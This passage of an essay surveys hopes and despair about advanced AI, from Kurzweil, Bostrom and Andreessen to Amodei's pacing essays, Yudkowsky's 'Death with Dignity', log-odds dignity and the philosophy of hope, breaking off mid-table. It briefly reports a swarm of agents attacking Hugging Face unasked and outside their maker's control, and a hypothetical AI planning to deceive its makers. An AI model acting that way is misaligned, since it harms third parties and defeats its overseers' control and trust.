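| What people hope for | What has to go right | What would disappoint them |
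|---|---|---|
| Escape from death and the limits of the body | Science masters ageing or learns to copy minds, soon enough for people now alive | Dying first, or a copy that turns out to be someone else |
| Abundance through the fastest possible progress | Growth continues and people remain masters of their machines | Stagnation, riches that reach only a few, or loss of control |
| Cures and prosperity, provided that people manage the dangers | Developers make AI safe before it becomes too powerful | A disaster, or a delay too long for the patients who are waiting |
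| A better future that people learn to imagine and work towards | People act on what they imagine, and their actions matter | Visions that change nothing |

### Escape from death and the body

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He reasons that technological advances speed up further advances, which he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. Kurzweil hopes to live to see the singularity, but he was born in 1948 and will be 97 in 2045. If medicine can't keep him alive until then, he will miss it even if his forecast is exactly right, whereas a reader of twenty could live to see it even if it came several decades late.

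The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Letter from Utopia*, offered no dates. His letter comes from a posthuman who claims to be one of the reader's possible futures and who asks the reader to make it real. It begins with the best moment of the reader's life and asks why life can't always be like that. The answer is that human bodies and brains aren't built for it, so people must rebuild them in three ways:

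- They must make life secure, first by curing the causes of early death, then by stopping ageing, and in time by moving their minds to "more durable media".
- They must expand their minds beyond those of any human genius. This includes gaining capacities that no human has, which people today miss no more than someone born deaf to music would miss a melody.
- They must raise their well-being, both by weeding out the roots of suffering in the brain and by making room for pleasures nobody has yet felt.

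Bostrom warns in the letter that carelessly removing painful emotions might damage the rest, because emotions have functions. His posthuman also fears that the pursuit of utopia will bring out the worst in people, yet defines guilt as the knowledge that people could have created utopia sooner. Bostrom urges both haste and patience but gives no rule for choosing between them. In *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, Andy Miah (2007) wrote back to "Posthumanity" that it sounded like a lovely place, and worried that his reply might make it less likely to exist.

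Readers may well doubt that the letter's author is their future self, since it has read every library in an instant and its thoughts and feelings are far beyond human ones. Bostrom answers that the change can be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult. That is a good reply for someone who slowly acquires a better memory and a longer life, but a weaker one for mind uploading, where the original person might wake up next to the computer and find that she is still going to die.

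People who hope to be uploaded may also have to wait longer than those who hope for medical advances. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably out of reach for the first 5 to 10 years after very powerful AI arrives.

### Successors who are not human

The happy citizens in Bostrom's letter include "artificial persons" whom humans might create. Some people would accept a future that contained only the artificial persons. Hans Moravec expected machines to replace biological life and thought of them as humanity's children. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems with rewards, has argued since 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not fear it. On this view, humanity matters because of its intelligence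 and its capacity for experience. If AI systems come to have more of both, their rise would be a success that humans could be glad about, as parents are when their children surpass them.

One reason to call the replacement of humanity by AI a catastrophe is that it might happen through AI systems killing everyone. Some eight billion people would then die against their will, even if a splendid civilization followed. People who welcome AI successors can reply that the transition might be peaceful, with humans gradually merging with machines or having fewer children.

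A peaceful handover could still go wrong if the successors felt nothing. Greaves's view that the end of Homo sapiens need not be a catastrophe holds only if the successors are sentient. Machines without feelings might fill the galaxy with cities and laboratories in which nobody enjoyed anything, which would defeat the hope for worthy heirs. Nobody would be there to notice, and there is no agreed test for sentience that could rule out this outcome beforehand.

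Other people object because they care about human beings in particular. Those who welcome AI successors may call this a prejudice in favour of their own species. But most people think it reasonable to care more about their own children than about other people's cleverer children, and they may feel the same about humanity.

This dispute is about what is worth having, which is unusual in arguments about extinction. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how quickly AI would become powerful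 and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only what guests of one podcast said on air, but it suggests that many hopeful and fearful people want much the same future.

### Abundance through speed

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm a16z, hopes for abundance. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but that only technology can sustain it forever. In a free market, he argues, better technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and entrepreneurs employ more people and machines to make those things. He expects AI, together with cheap nuclear energy, to greatly speed up this cycle. If intelligence and energy became almost free, he thinks, physical goods would cost as little as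 pencils, and the world could support 50 billion people or more.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. 404 Media reported when the manifesto appeared that Andreessen displayed the acronym in his Twitter handle, linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders and shared its picture of a struggle between accelerationists and "decels", who want to slow down. He disagrees with some of them about what the progress is for. The movement's founders wrote in 2022 that they felt no particular allegiance to biological life, while Andreessen insists that the machines work for people. His firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted a podcast episode in which the firm's two founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), answer questions about the manifesto.

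Andreessen concludes from this hope that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and wartime accidents. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". The argument is strong if the speed of AI development doesn't affect the danger. If it does, the lives that a delay might save have to be counted too. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI could save every one of them, and that a year's delay would lower the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. The delay would lead to 60 million deaths but prevent about 80 million in expectation, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks a delay would reduce the risk by much less should side with Andreessen.

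He avoids this calculation by denying that there is such a risk. In the manifesto, he lists "existential risk" among the names used for a campaign to demoralize society, and declares that people "will always be the masters of technology". His hope depends on that claim, which he supports only by dismissing the alternative as a victim mentality. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the company Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. They did little damage, but for a while OpenAI did not control them.

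Even if people stay in control, the abundance may not reach everyone. Andreessen replies by citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates, leaving 98% for the rest of society. That is good evidence that inventors don't keep most of the benefit, but it doesn't show how the rest of society divides its share. If a new drug creates $100 of value and its maker keeps $2, the other $98 could all go to patients in rich countries. The estimate also describes past technologies, whose users mostly still had wages to spend.

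Andreessen says he is not a utopian and that his philosophy is material, not political. The journalist David Meyer (2023) objected in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer seems right on both points, since Andreessen names socialism, central planning and the precautionary principle as enemies, and wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". Andreessen also invests in technology companies for a living, so he would profit from the policies he recommends. This is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

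### Cures, provided that people are careful

Amodei hopes for many of the same things as Andreessen, but he expects them only if people manage the risks. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields and can work alone for weeks. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much faster biology would advance with its help.

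His answer starts from the observation that a few discoveries drive most of the field. By his estimate there is about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and together they account for more than half of all progress. He gives three reasons for thinking that more intelligence would produce more of them:

- The same researchers often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
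- Many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR as part of bacterial immune systems since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.

Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. He doubts that it could compress a century into one year, because cells and animals develop at their own speed and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Clinical trials would slow progress less than one might fear. They take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months.

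He expects this compressed century to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years, though he calls these guesses. He notes that deaths from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. At the current rate, a 95% fall would take almost 150 years, so he must be expecting AI to speed up the decline. For lifespan, he points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. As he acknowledges, that came mostly from saving children, which is a different problem from slowing ageing in adults. Drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% are more relevant evidence, though people often respond differently from rats.

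Amodei worries more than Andreessen about who would benefit. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He guesses that perhaps half the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His dream scenario for their economies is growth of 20% a year, which would multiply incomes about sixfold in a decade if the population stayed the same. He is less confident about this than about medicine, because intelligence can't fix corruption and weak institutions as readily as it might solve a biological problem. He also sees no strong reason to think AI naturally favours democracy or peace, since it would help dictators with propaganda and surveillance too.

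Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, hoped for an abundance like Andreessen's in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that the takeoff had already begun, and that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He called the process gentle because people living through it adapt to each new wonder and soon take it for granted. But he attached conditions: developers should first solve how to make AI systems reliably act on what people want in the long run, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no one person, company or country controls too much of it.

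By September 2026, Amodei had come to think these conditions needed more time. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI was now helping to build its own successors, which had sped up progress drastically since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He called first for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, then for companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress, and finally for governments to seek a worldwide agreement. He thought even "an extra year or two" spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk.

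Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. The delay of a year or two that he requests would mean more deaths like his father's. Someone who shares his hope but thinks the risk is tiny should therefore oppose the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is large may find it far too short.

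Several critics hold the latter view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks of developing AI very small, so it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

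The second essay also contained a concrete promise that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks this promise amounts to slowing down to 85. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems would need six more generations of self-improvement. The waits would then total 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei had said would help. Amodei calls the wait a first small step, so the fairer criticism is that no one yet knows how large the later steps will be.

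Others suspect a commercial motive because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* noted. Amodei anticipated such suspicions in 2024, when he explained that he wrote little about AI's benefits partly because companies that praise them sound like propagandists, and because too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul. Asking for a slowdown is an unusual way to sell a product, though a leading company loses little if its rivals slow down too. Whatever Anthropic's motives, outside evaluators could at least check whether it does what it promises.

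### Having nothing left to do

If all of this succeeds and AI does every job better than people can, people might be healthy and rich but find that nothing they do matters. Andreessen doesn't expect this. He argues that human wants are infinite, so there will always be more work, and that comparative advantage guarantees employment whatever machines can do. Comparative advantage is the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to employ him and spend her time operating.

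The principle shows that the secretary will have something to sell, but it sets no minimum on the price. If a machine can type the same letters for a penny, he can charge only about a penny. Amodei thinks comparative advantage will protect workers as long as AI is better at only part of each job, but that AI will eventually become too cheap and capable for this to last. He suggests that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be a small part of the solution. Andreessen thinks such an income would turn people into "zoo animals".

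An income would not give people a purpose, however. Many people find purpose in activities outside work, and *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) examines what would happen if technology made those pointless too. A retired man might exercise to stay fit, tend a garden so that his family can eat fresh vegetables, and help his granddaughter with her homework. In the "solved world" of the book's subtitle, a pill would keep him fit, a robot would grow better vegetables, and his granddaughter would have a more patient tutor.

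Amodei replies that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games although others are far better at them, and he thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships. This reply works well for things people do for their own sake, but less well for things they do because someone needs them. The grandfather may still enjoy the homework hour, but he would know that the girl could do without him. Bostrom suggests, among other answers, that people can give themselves purposes, as climbers do when they refuse to take a helicopter to the summit. The third transformation in his letter offers another answer, since people who could redesign their feelings need never feel useless. That would solve the problem if being needed matters only because people like to feel needed, but it would only hide the problem if being needed matters in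 itself.

### Hope as a practice

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, runs a programme called Existential Hope, which invites people to describe futures they would want to live in. SJ Beard, a philosopher who studies existential risk at Cambridge, published a book on existential hope in 2025. People who practise this kind of hope picture a good future in enough detail to see what would lead to it, and then work on that. Amodei gives a reason to do this when he writes that fear can motivate people, but they also need something to fight for. Andreessen ends his manifesto with the physicist David Deutsch's remark that people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and everyone is responsible for it. That remark fits this practice better than it fits a spiral that never ends, since no one needs to take responsibility for something bound to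 happen.

This hope can survive bad news that would defeat the others. An engineer who thinks humanity has a 5% chance of a good outcome can still ask what that outcome would look like and which of her decisions would make it more likely. But this hope can also become a pastime. A group might spend its weekends designing the cities of 2100 while a handful of companies decide whether cities will still exist then. Supporters can answer that lawmakers and engineers also need to know what they are aiming for, and that people who only list dangers never work this out. That answer is convincing for people with some influence, but a bus driver who imagines an excellent future can do little to bring it about besides vote and persuade others to do the same.

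The film-maker Daniel Roher tried to combine hope and fear in his March 2026 documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. The word joins "apocalypse" and "optimist". Since nobody can expect both a catastrophe and its absence, an apocaloptimist is presumably someone who thinks that the catastrophe could happen and that people can still prevent it. The film met with a mixed reception, and Roher said in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times that he had expected it to have a bigger impact. When alarm about AI spread in September, friends and relatives began calling to ask what he thought of the risks.

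### A future that comes to meet people

Some religious hope doesn't depend on what technology achieves. *AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, an essay on the religion website Patheos, explains that "apocalypse" originally meant an uncovering, and that ancient apocalypses offered hope as well as terror. The essay criticizes the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* for using only the terror. The film shows a robot's foot crushing a skull and warns of an immortal dictator, but gives viewers no idea what they might do or want instead.

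The essay draws on the theologian John Haught, who describes biblical faith as the experience of being grasped by a future that "comes to meet us" and makes people new. Kurzweil extrapolates the future from past trends, whereas Haught thinks people receive the future as well as build it. A believer with this kind of hope can keep it even if neither a cure for ageing nor a safe superintelligence ever comes.

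Haught's admirers can accept the sceptic's objection that a hope no event can disappoint doesn't predict anything, because they don't offer their faith as a forecast. The more practical worry is that people who trust in a future that comes by itself will leave AI to others. The essay instead encourages believers to take part, and cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that society must stop chasing new technology and start steering it. Believers who follow that advice will need to judge the dangers of AI from the same evidence as everyone else.

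## Is despair reasonable if the odds are bad?

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong a new strategy for his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue, or even try very hard to solve it. Since survival was out of reach, he suggested, the aim should be to help humanity die with a little more dignity.

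Yudkowsky explained his pessimism by imagining a researcher at an AI company who finds signs that a new system may be planning to deceive its makers. The managers ask her what to do, and she has no answer, because spotting such a plan doesn't show how to build a system without one. The managers carry on, since the warning might be wrong and their rivals are close behind. He thought that even if the two most careful companies stopped, a third would destroy the world about a year later.

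Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, and some readers wondered whether he meant it. At the end, an imaginary reader asks if it is all a joke. Yudkowsky says yes, of course, and then tells the reader to choose what to believe by working out what is true. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and this exchange were jokes. The estimate was Yudkowsky's own, not all of MIRI's. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers estimated the danger at between 66% and 98%.

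Despite its title, the post advised people to keep working. When an imaginary reader asked whether dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, Yudkowsky answered that this would hardly improve the odds. He did say he had worn himself out in the years when he put the chance of survival at around 50%, and was now trying a little less hard. He told readers not to lie about the odds to keep people calm, and not to resort to violent or dishonest schemes out of desperation.

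Yudkowsky also warned against the temptation to keep one's spirits up with convenient assumptions. A researcher might reason that if her plan can't work, everyone will die anyway, so she may as well assume it can. He replied that people who do this once tend to do it again. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, she is planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He thought she should plan for the world she believes she lives in and be ready for a lucky surprise, without assuming she knows what it will be.

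### Measuring dignity

Yudkowsky proposed, half in jest, to measure dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, or *p*/(1 − *p*) if the chance of surviving is *p*, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so a project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity.

| Chance of survival | Odds of survival | Gain in log odds | Gain in probability |
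|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | From 1:999 to 1:499 | About 1 bit | 0.1 percentage points |
| From 33.3% to 50% | From 1:2 to 1:1 | 1 bit | 16.7 percentage points |

The second improvement adds about 167 times as much probability as the first, but both earn the same dignity.

Yudkowsky chose to measure progress in log odds of survival because people find it hard to stay motivated when doubling humanity's chances only takes them, as he put it, from 0% to 0%. A simple model suggests that this measure also tracks real progress. Suppose that humanity survives if its safety research is good enough, but nobody knows how good it has to be, and that the chance of success rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as the research improves. Equal improvements in the research then add the same number of bits to the log odds, wherever humanity is on the curve. Near the bottom, an improvement barely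 changes the probability, but it moves humanity just as far towards the steep part.

In the discussion that followed, someone compared this to surviving a plane crash at sea. Two passengers know the shore is to the west. One thinks it is a few miles away and the other a thousand, so they disagree about whether they will live, but they can agree on how far they have swum and which way to go. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, liked the measure for this reason. He imagined a great research success that lowers the risk from 99% to 98% by Yudkowsky's estimate and from 20% to 10% by his own. The gain in the probability of survival would be ten times larger by Christiano's estimate, but in log odds the gain would be 1.0 bits for Yudkowsky and 1.2 for Christiano.

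Bits also make it easier to see how small gains add up. Starting from 0.1%, ten bits raise the chance of survival to about 51%, with the tenth adding nearly 17 percentage points. Someone who contributes the first bit can therefore see it as groundwork for the others. But if nobody contributes the other nine, the chance stays at 0.2%.

By this measure, a research group could gain one bit every year and feel that it was making steady progress while humanity remained almost certain to die. The measure would also be a poor guide to choosing whom to help. A doctor who can raise one patient's chance of recovery from 0.1% to 0.2%, or another's from 33.3% to 50%, should plainly treat the second, even though either choice would gain one bit.

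Measuring dignity in log odds of survival can also mislead people about gambles. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to leave it with 0.1% or 1%. The gamble is better because its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone who maximized average dignity would turn it down. Defenders of the measure answered that the probability of survival is what ultimately matters, and that log odds are only a rule of thumb for the small steps along the way. They compared someone following this rule to a gambler who expects many more bets and so never stakes everything on one, even at slightly favourable odds. That seems a good defence, but it makes dignity a way to stay motivated and not a separate goal. Nobody can measure a project's effect on humanity's log odds, so people who use the measure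 still rely on judgement.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish accepted the strategy but disliked the name. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he wrote that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people who choose to end their lives, and he found the phrase depressing. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would save a losing player. Suppose only two of the 40 cards left in her deck can save her, and she will lose unless she draws one now. She has a 5% chance, and she should set up her position so that either card would win the game, rather than play to lose more slowly.

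Ladish thought that a good player can know she will probably lose and still look for a way to win, without deceiving herself. Yudkowsky had told readers not to set their hearts on survival, but Ladish didn't want to give up hope. Thinking about a glorious transhumanist future helped him get up in the morning, and he saw no conflict between this and a grim estimate of the odds.

Several readers replied that a card player can look through her deck, whereas nobody knows all of humanity's outs. A card player who bets everything on one card loses nothing if she would have lost anyway. But an activist who wrongly decides that sabotaging a laboratory is the only way left to save the world may ruin a negotiation that she didn't know about and that would have succeeded. Ladish answered that people without an out should start by searching for one, and that most violent plans are stupid and don't work.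 He added that people drawn to such plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That example is not very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people.

Others feared that Yudkowsky's post would demoralize the people most likely to help. The most prominent reply called his framing tantamount to giving up. Its writer said that if the world survived, he didn't want to look back and remember that he had aimed at dignity. Another reader reported being moved to tears. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation after hearing Yudkowsky insist that every plan would fail, though Ladish wasn't sure how common this was. But at least one reader wrote that the post had finally convinced him to work on alignment, because he had realized that the experts had no plan.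 These reactions come from people who chose to comment, so they show that the same message can discourage some people and motivate others, but not how common either reaction is.

### Were the odds that bad?

Christiano questioned the estimate itself. Yudkowsky followed his April post in June with a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and Christiano responded with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed with much of the list. He thought that powerful AI had a good chance of taking control from humanity for ever, that it might happen soon, and that governments might respond badly even if they saw it coming. He also agreed that people who think the situation looks doomed should try to improve the log odds instead of pinning their hopes on one lucky assumption. But he considered Yudkowsky's confidence far greater than his arguments could support, and he gave several reasons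 for expecting better odds:

- Researchers may get only one chance to align the first AI system that could overpower humanity, but they can learn from experiments and failures with weaker systems before that.
- AI systems will probably be able to speed up alignment research before they become capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Humanity doesn't need any particular plan to succeed. Future researchers can choose among many approaches, and some of the problems may turn out to be easier than they look.
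- Yudkowsky inferred that alignment is extremely hard largely from his own failure to solve it. Society as a whole had put very little effort into the problem, and a small institute would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

The last of these is persuasive as a criticism of certainty. If a handful of people fail to climb a mountain, that shows the climb isn't easy, but not that it's impossible. Christiano concluded that nobody knew how hard alignment was, not that it was easy. His first two points are less decisive, because companies may ignore what they learn from the experiments, and researchers who use AI to help with alignment have to know when to trust it. He himself conceded that people could build valuable products without solving alignment and might therefore push ahead.

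Someone who moves from Yudkowsky's estimate to Christiano's has much less to despair about, but still faces a danger that most people would not tolerate in any other technology. For example, few people would board an aeroplane with a one in five chance of crashing.

### From dignity to a treaty

Yudkowsky's hopes shifted from research to politics. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Nate Soares judged in 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. In his 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for governments to halt advanced AI development. He wanted an international agreement that countries would enforce, if necessary, by destroying a data centre that broke it. He later told an interviewer that he had assumed such an idea had no popular support but might have been wrong, and that it seemed to "lack dignity" not even to say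 what ought to be done.

Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the institute's top priority was now public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about politics.

Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to the public in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers don't know how to give a superhuman AI the goals they intend, so by default people would lose control of it and die. The book also imagines how this might happen and proposes an international ban. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander contrasts this approach with that of more cautious campaigners, who try to stay on good terms with industry and government. He describes MIRI as betting that the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might act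 if someone stated the danger plainly.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Is the situation hopeless?* with a flat no, and call the fight "genuinely doable". These positions are consistent because people might halt development. The chance of survival is the chance that people halt development until they know how to do it safely, plus the chance that they don't halt it but survive anyway. Suppose that humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving a superintelligence built with today's methods. If a halt is impossible, its total chance is 1%. If there is a 10% chance of a halt, the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 10.9%. Someone who comes to believe that a halt is possible can therefore become much more hopeful without thinking the technology is any safer.

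The odds of a halt depend on governments. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who expect AI to kill them and their children will sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. They admit that whether leaders will come to believe this is an open question, and that the treaty would need monitoring and enforcement because some may not. Researchers who have drafted such an agreement think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist. The Soviet Union and the United States limited their nuclear weapons, but neither expected those weapons to cure cancer or make it rich, so countries would be giving up more by banning AI.

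Yudkowsky told the New York Times that if the book led to anything less than an effective treaty, it would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*. His 2022 post is some evidence that the website doesn't offer recruits more hope than he feels, since he said there that people who lie to keep others hopeful can't be trusted when it matters. Still, "doable" is a judgement about politics, in which he has no special expertise.

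The book's case for its conditional claim is also incomplete. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reader who thinks alignment has a 50% chance of failing, and that a misaligned AI would then have a 50% chance of overpowering everyone, should put the risk at 25%. That would still be a strong reason to want a treaty, but it is far below the certainty implied by "everyone dies".

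### What hope adds to trying

Yudkowsky advised people to work for survival without getting their hopes up, while Ladish thought they would work better if they hoped. Philosophers have asked what hope adds, when the odds are poor, to wanting an outcome and believing it is possible.

Bovens (1999), in *The value of hope*, argued that hope can help people get what they hope for. Many people are too wary of risk, and picturing success may lead them to take a worthwhile chance they would otherwise refuse. A young researcher might turn down a project with a 2% chance of working because it feels like a waste of three years. If she hopes it will work, she may see that the chance is worth taking. Bovens also thought hope valuable for its own sake. It brings the pleasure of anticipation even if the outcome never comes, and hoping that someone will do well is part of loving them.

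Parents who expect the worst may still find something to hope for that is within their power. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* was written by a father who doesn't know whether his young daughter will live to be a teenager. His wife wrote to the child that they might not be able to offer her a good world, but hoped to offer her a good childhood.

Picturing success also has drawbacks. It may make success look likelier than it is, as Schopenhauer feared, and it makes the disappointment worse if success doesn't come. Yudkowsky was guarding against both. Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, still counts such picturing as a necessary part of hope. A person who follows Yudkowsky's advice wants survival and thinks it barely possible, but she tries not to picture it, so by Bovens's definition she does not hope for it. She may still work for it as hard as anyone. If so, people don't need hope in order to try,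 though it can help them.

Adrienne Martin offers another account of what hope adds. In *How We Hope* (2013), she argues that people who hope for an outcome treat their desire for it as a good reason to feel, imagine and plan in certain ways. In her example, Alan and Bess have terminal cancer and join a trial of a drug that has less than a 1% chance of curing them. Both know the odds, and Alan longs to live as much as Bess does. He takes part mainly to help future patients, while Bess says that the hope of being the lucky one keeps her going. Martin thinks that Bess, unlike Alan, considers the small chance good enough to give her a reason to picture her recovery and make plans that depend on it.

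This also separates the two engineers who agreed on a 5% chance of survival. The hopeful one treats her desire as a reason to make plans, such as learning about treaties or training students for work that will matter only if there is a future. The despairing one has the same desire but thinks it gives him no reason to do anything. On Martin's account, he may be right about the probability. They disagree about the practical question of what a 5% chance can justify.

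Yudkowsky's position in 2022 falls between the two. He treated his desire for survival as a reason to plan and work, but not to feel hopeful or daydream about success. Martin's account fits Ladish better, since Ladish lets the desire guide his feelings and imagination too. It seems wrong to insist that only one of them can have the correct attitude. If both estimate the odds honestly and plan sensibly, the better attitude for each is probably the one that lets him carry on.

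Some people have a further reason to hope that doesn't depend on results. Claudia Blöser and Titus Stahl argue in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity* that losing certain hopes would mean giving up an important part of who one is. The commenter who didn't want to become a person aiming at dignity had this kind of reason. A doctor who has spent her life fighting a disease might have one too, if she couldn't stop hoping for a cure without becoming a different sort of person.

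Such reasons can also trap people. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be valuable, and who can't bring himself to stop as evidence mounts that it is impossible. The hope may be central to who he is, but it is taking up the rest of his life. He might keep his love of invention and build something else. Alignment researchers are not in his position, since nobody has shown that their problem is insoluble. But they too can keep their goal while giving up a method, as MIRI did when it made politics its priority.

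### Hope without a picture of the good

Bovens and Martin both assume that a person can say what she hopes for, but Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about people who could not. Lear starts with Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, who said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened". Plenty Coups lived for decades afterwards and did a great deal, so Lear asks what he could have meant.

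Lear finds the answer in what happened to counting coups, a custom in which a warrior showed his courage by, for instance, striking an armed enemy with a stick and getting away. Once the Crow lived on a reservation and could no longer go to war, a man could still hit someone with a stick, but it would not count as a coup. Nobody could become an excellent warrior or raise a son to be one. This went beyond failing to live well by their own standards, because those standards no longer applied to anything the Crow could do.

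As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo would vanish and that a storm would fell every tree but one, in which the chickadee lived. The Crow knew this small bird as a good listener that learns from others. The elders took the dream to mean that the tribe could survive if it also listened and learned. Lear thinks the dream gave Plenty Coups grounds for radical hope. Plenty Coups led the Crow accordingly, urged the young to get an education, and helped the tribe keep part of its land.

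A posthuman transition might do something similar to people today. Much of what they admire depends on human limits. Courage needs danger, a parent's devotion needs a child who depends on it, and much of what people mean by a full life assumes that it will end. People who could copy their minds or redesign their feelings might find that some of these words no longer described anything. Someone today could still hope that these people would discover other things worth living for, just as Plenty Coups hoped for a good he couldn't describe.

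Radical hope needs survivors who can look back on what they have lost and slowly find out what else is possible. If AI killed everyone, the hope that something good would emerge could only be for other beings, such as sentient machines. The comparison with the Crow works best for a future in which people survive but no longer run the world, because that would be closest to what happened to the Crow.

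Lear's idea is open to abuse, though. If a person doesn't have to say what she hopes for, no outcome can clearly disappoint her. An AI company could then ask the public to trust that whatever replaces their way of life will be good in a way they can't yet understand. Plenty Coups had little choice, since the buffalo were gone and the United States government controlled where his people could live. People who still have a say in whether to build superintelligence may reasonably want a better description of what would replace their current lives.

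### From bad odds to giving up

"Despair" can mean believing that a good outcome is very unlikely, or deciding to stop trying. People often treat the belief as enough reason for the decision, but a person's reason to try depends mainly on how much difference her effort makes, and she can't learn that from the odds alone.

Consider four people who could work on AI safety, with invented numbers.

| | Chance of survival if she does nothing | Chance of survival if she tries | Difference |
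|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10% | 0.10% | None |
| Beth | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.01 percentage points |
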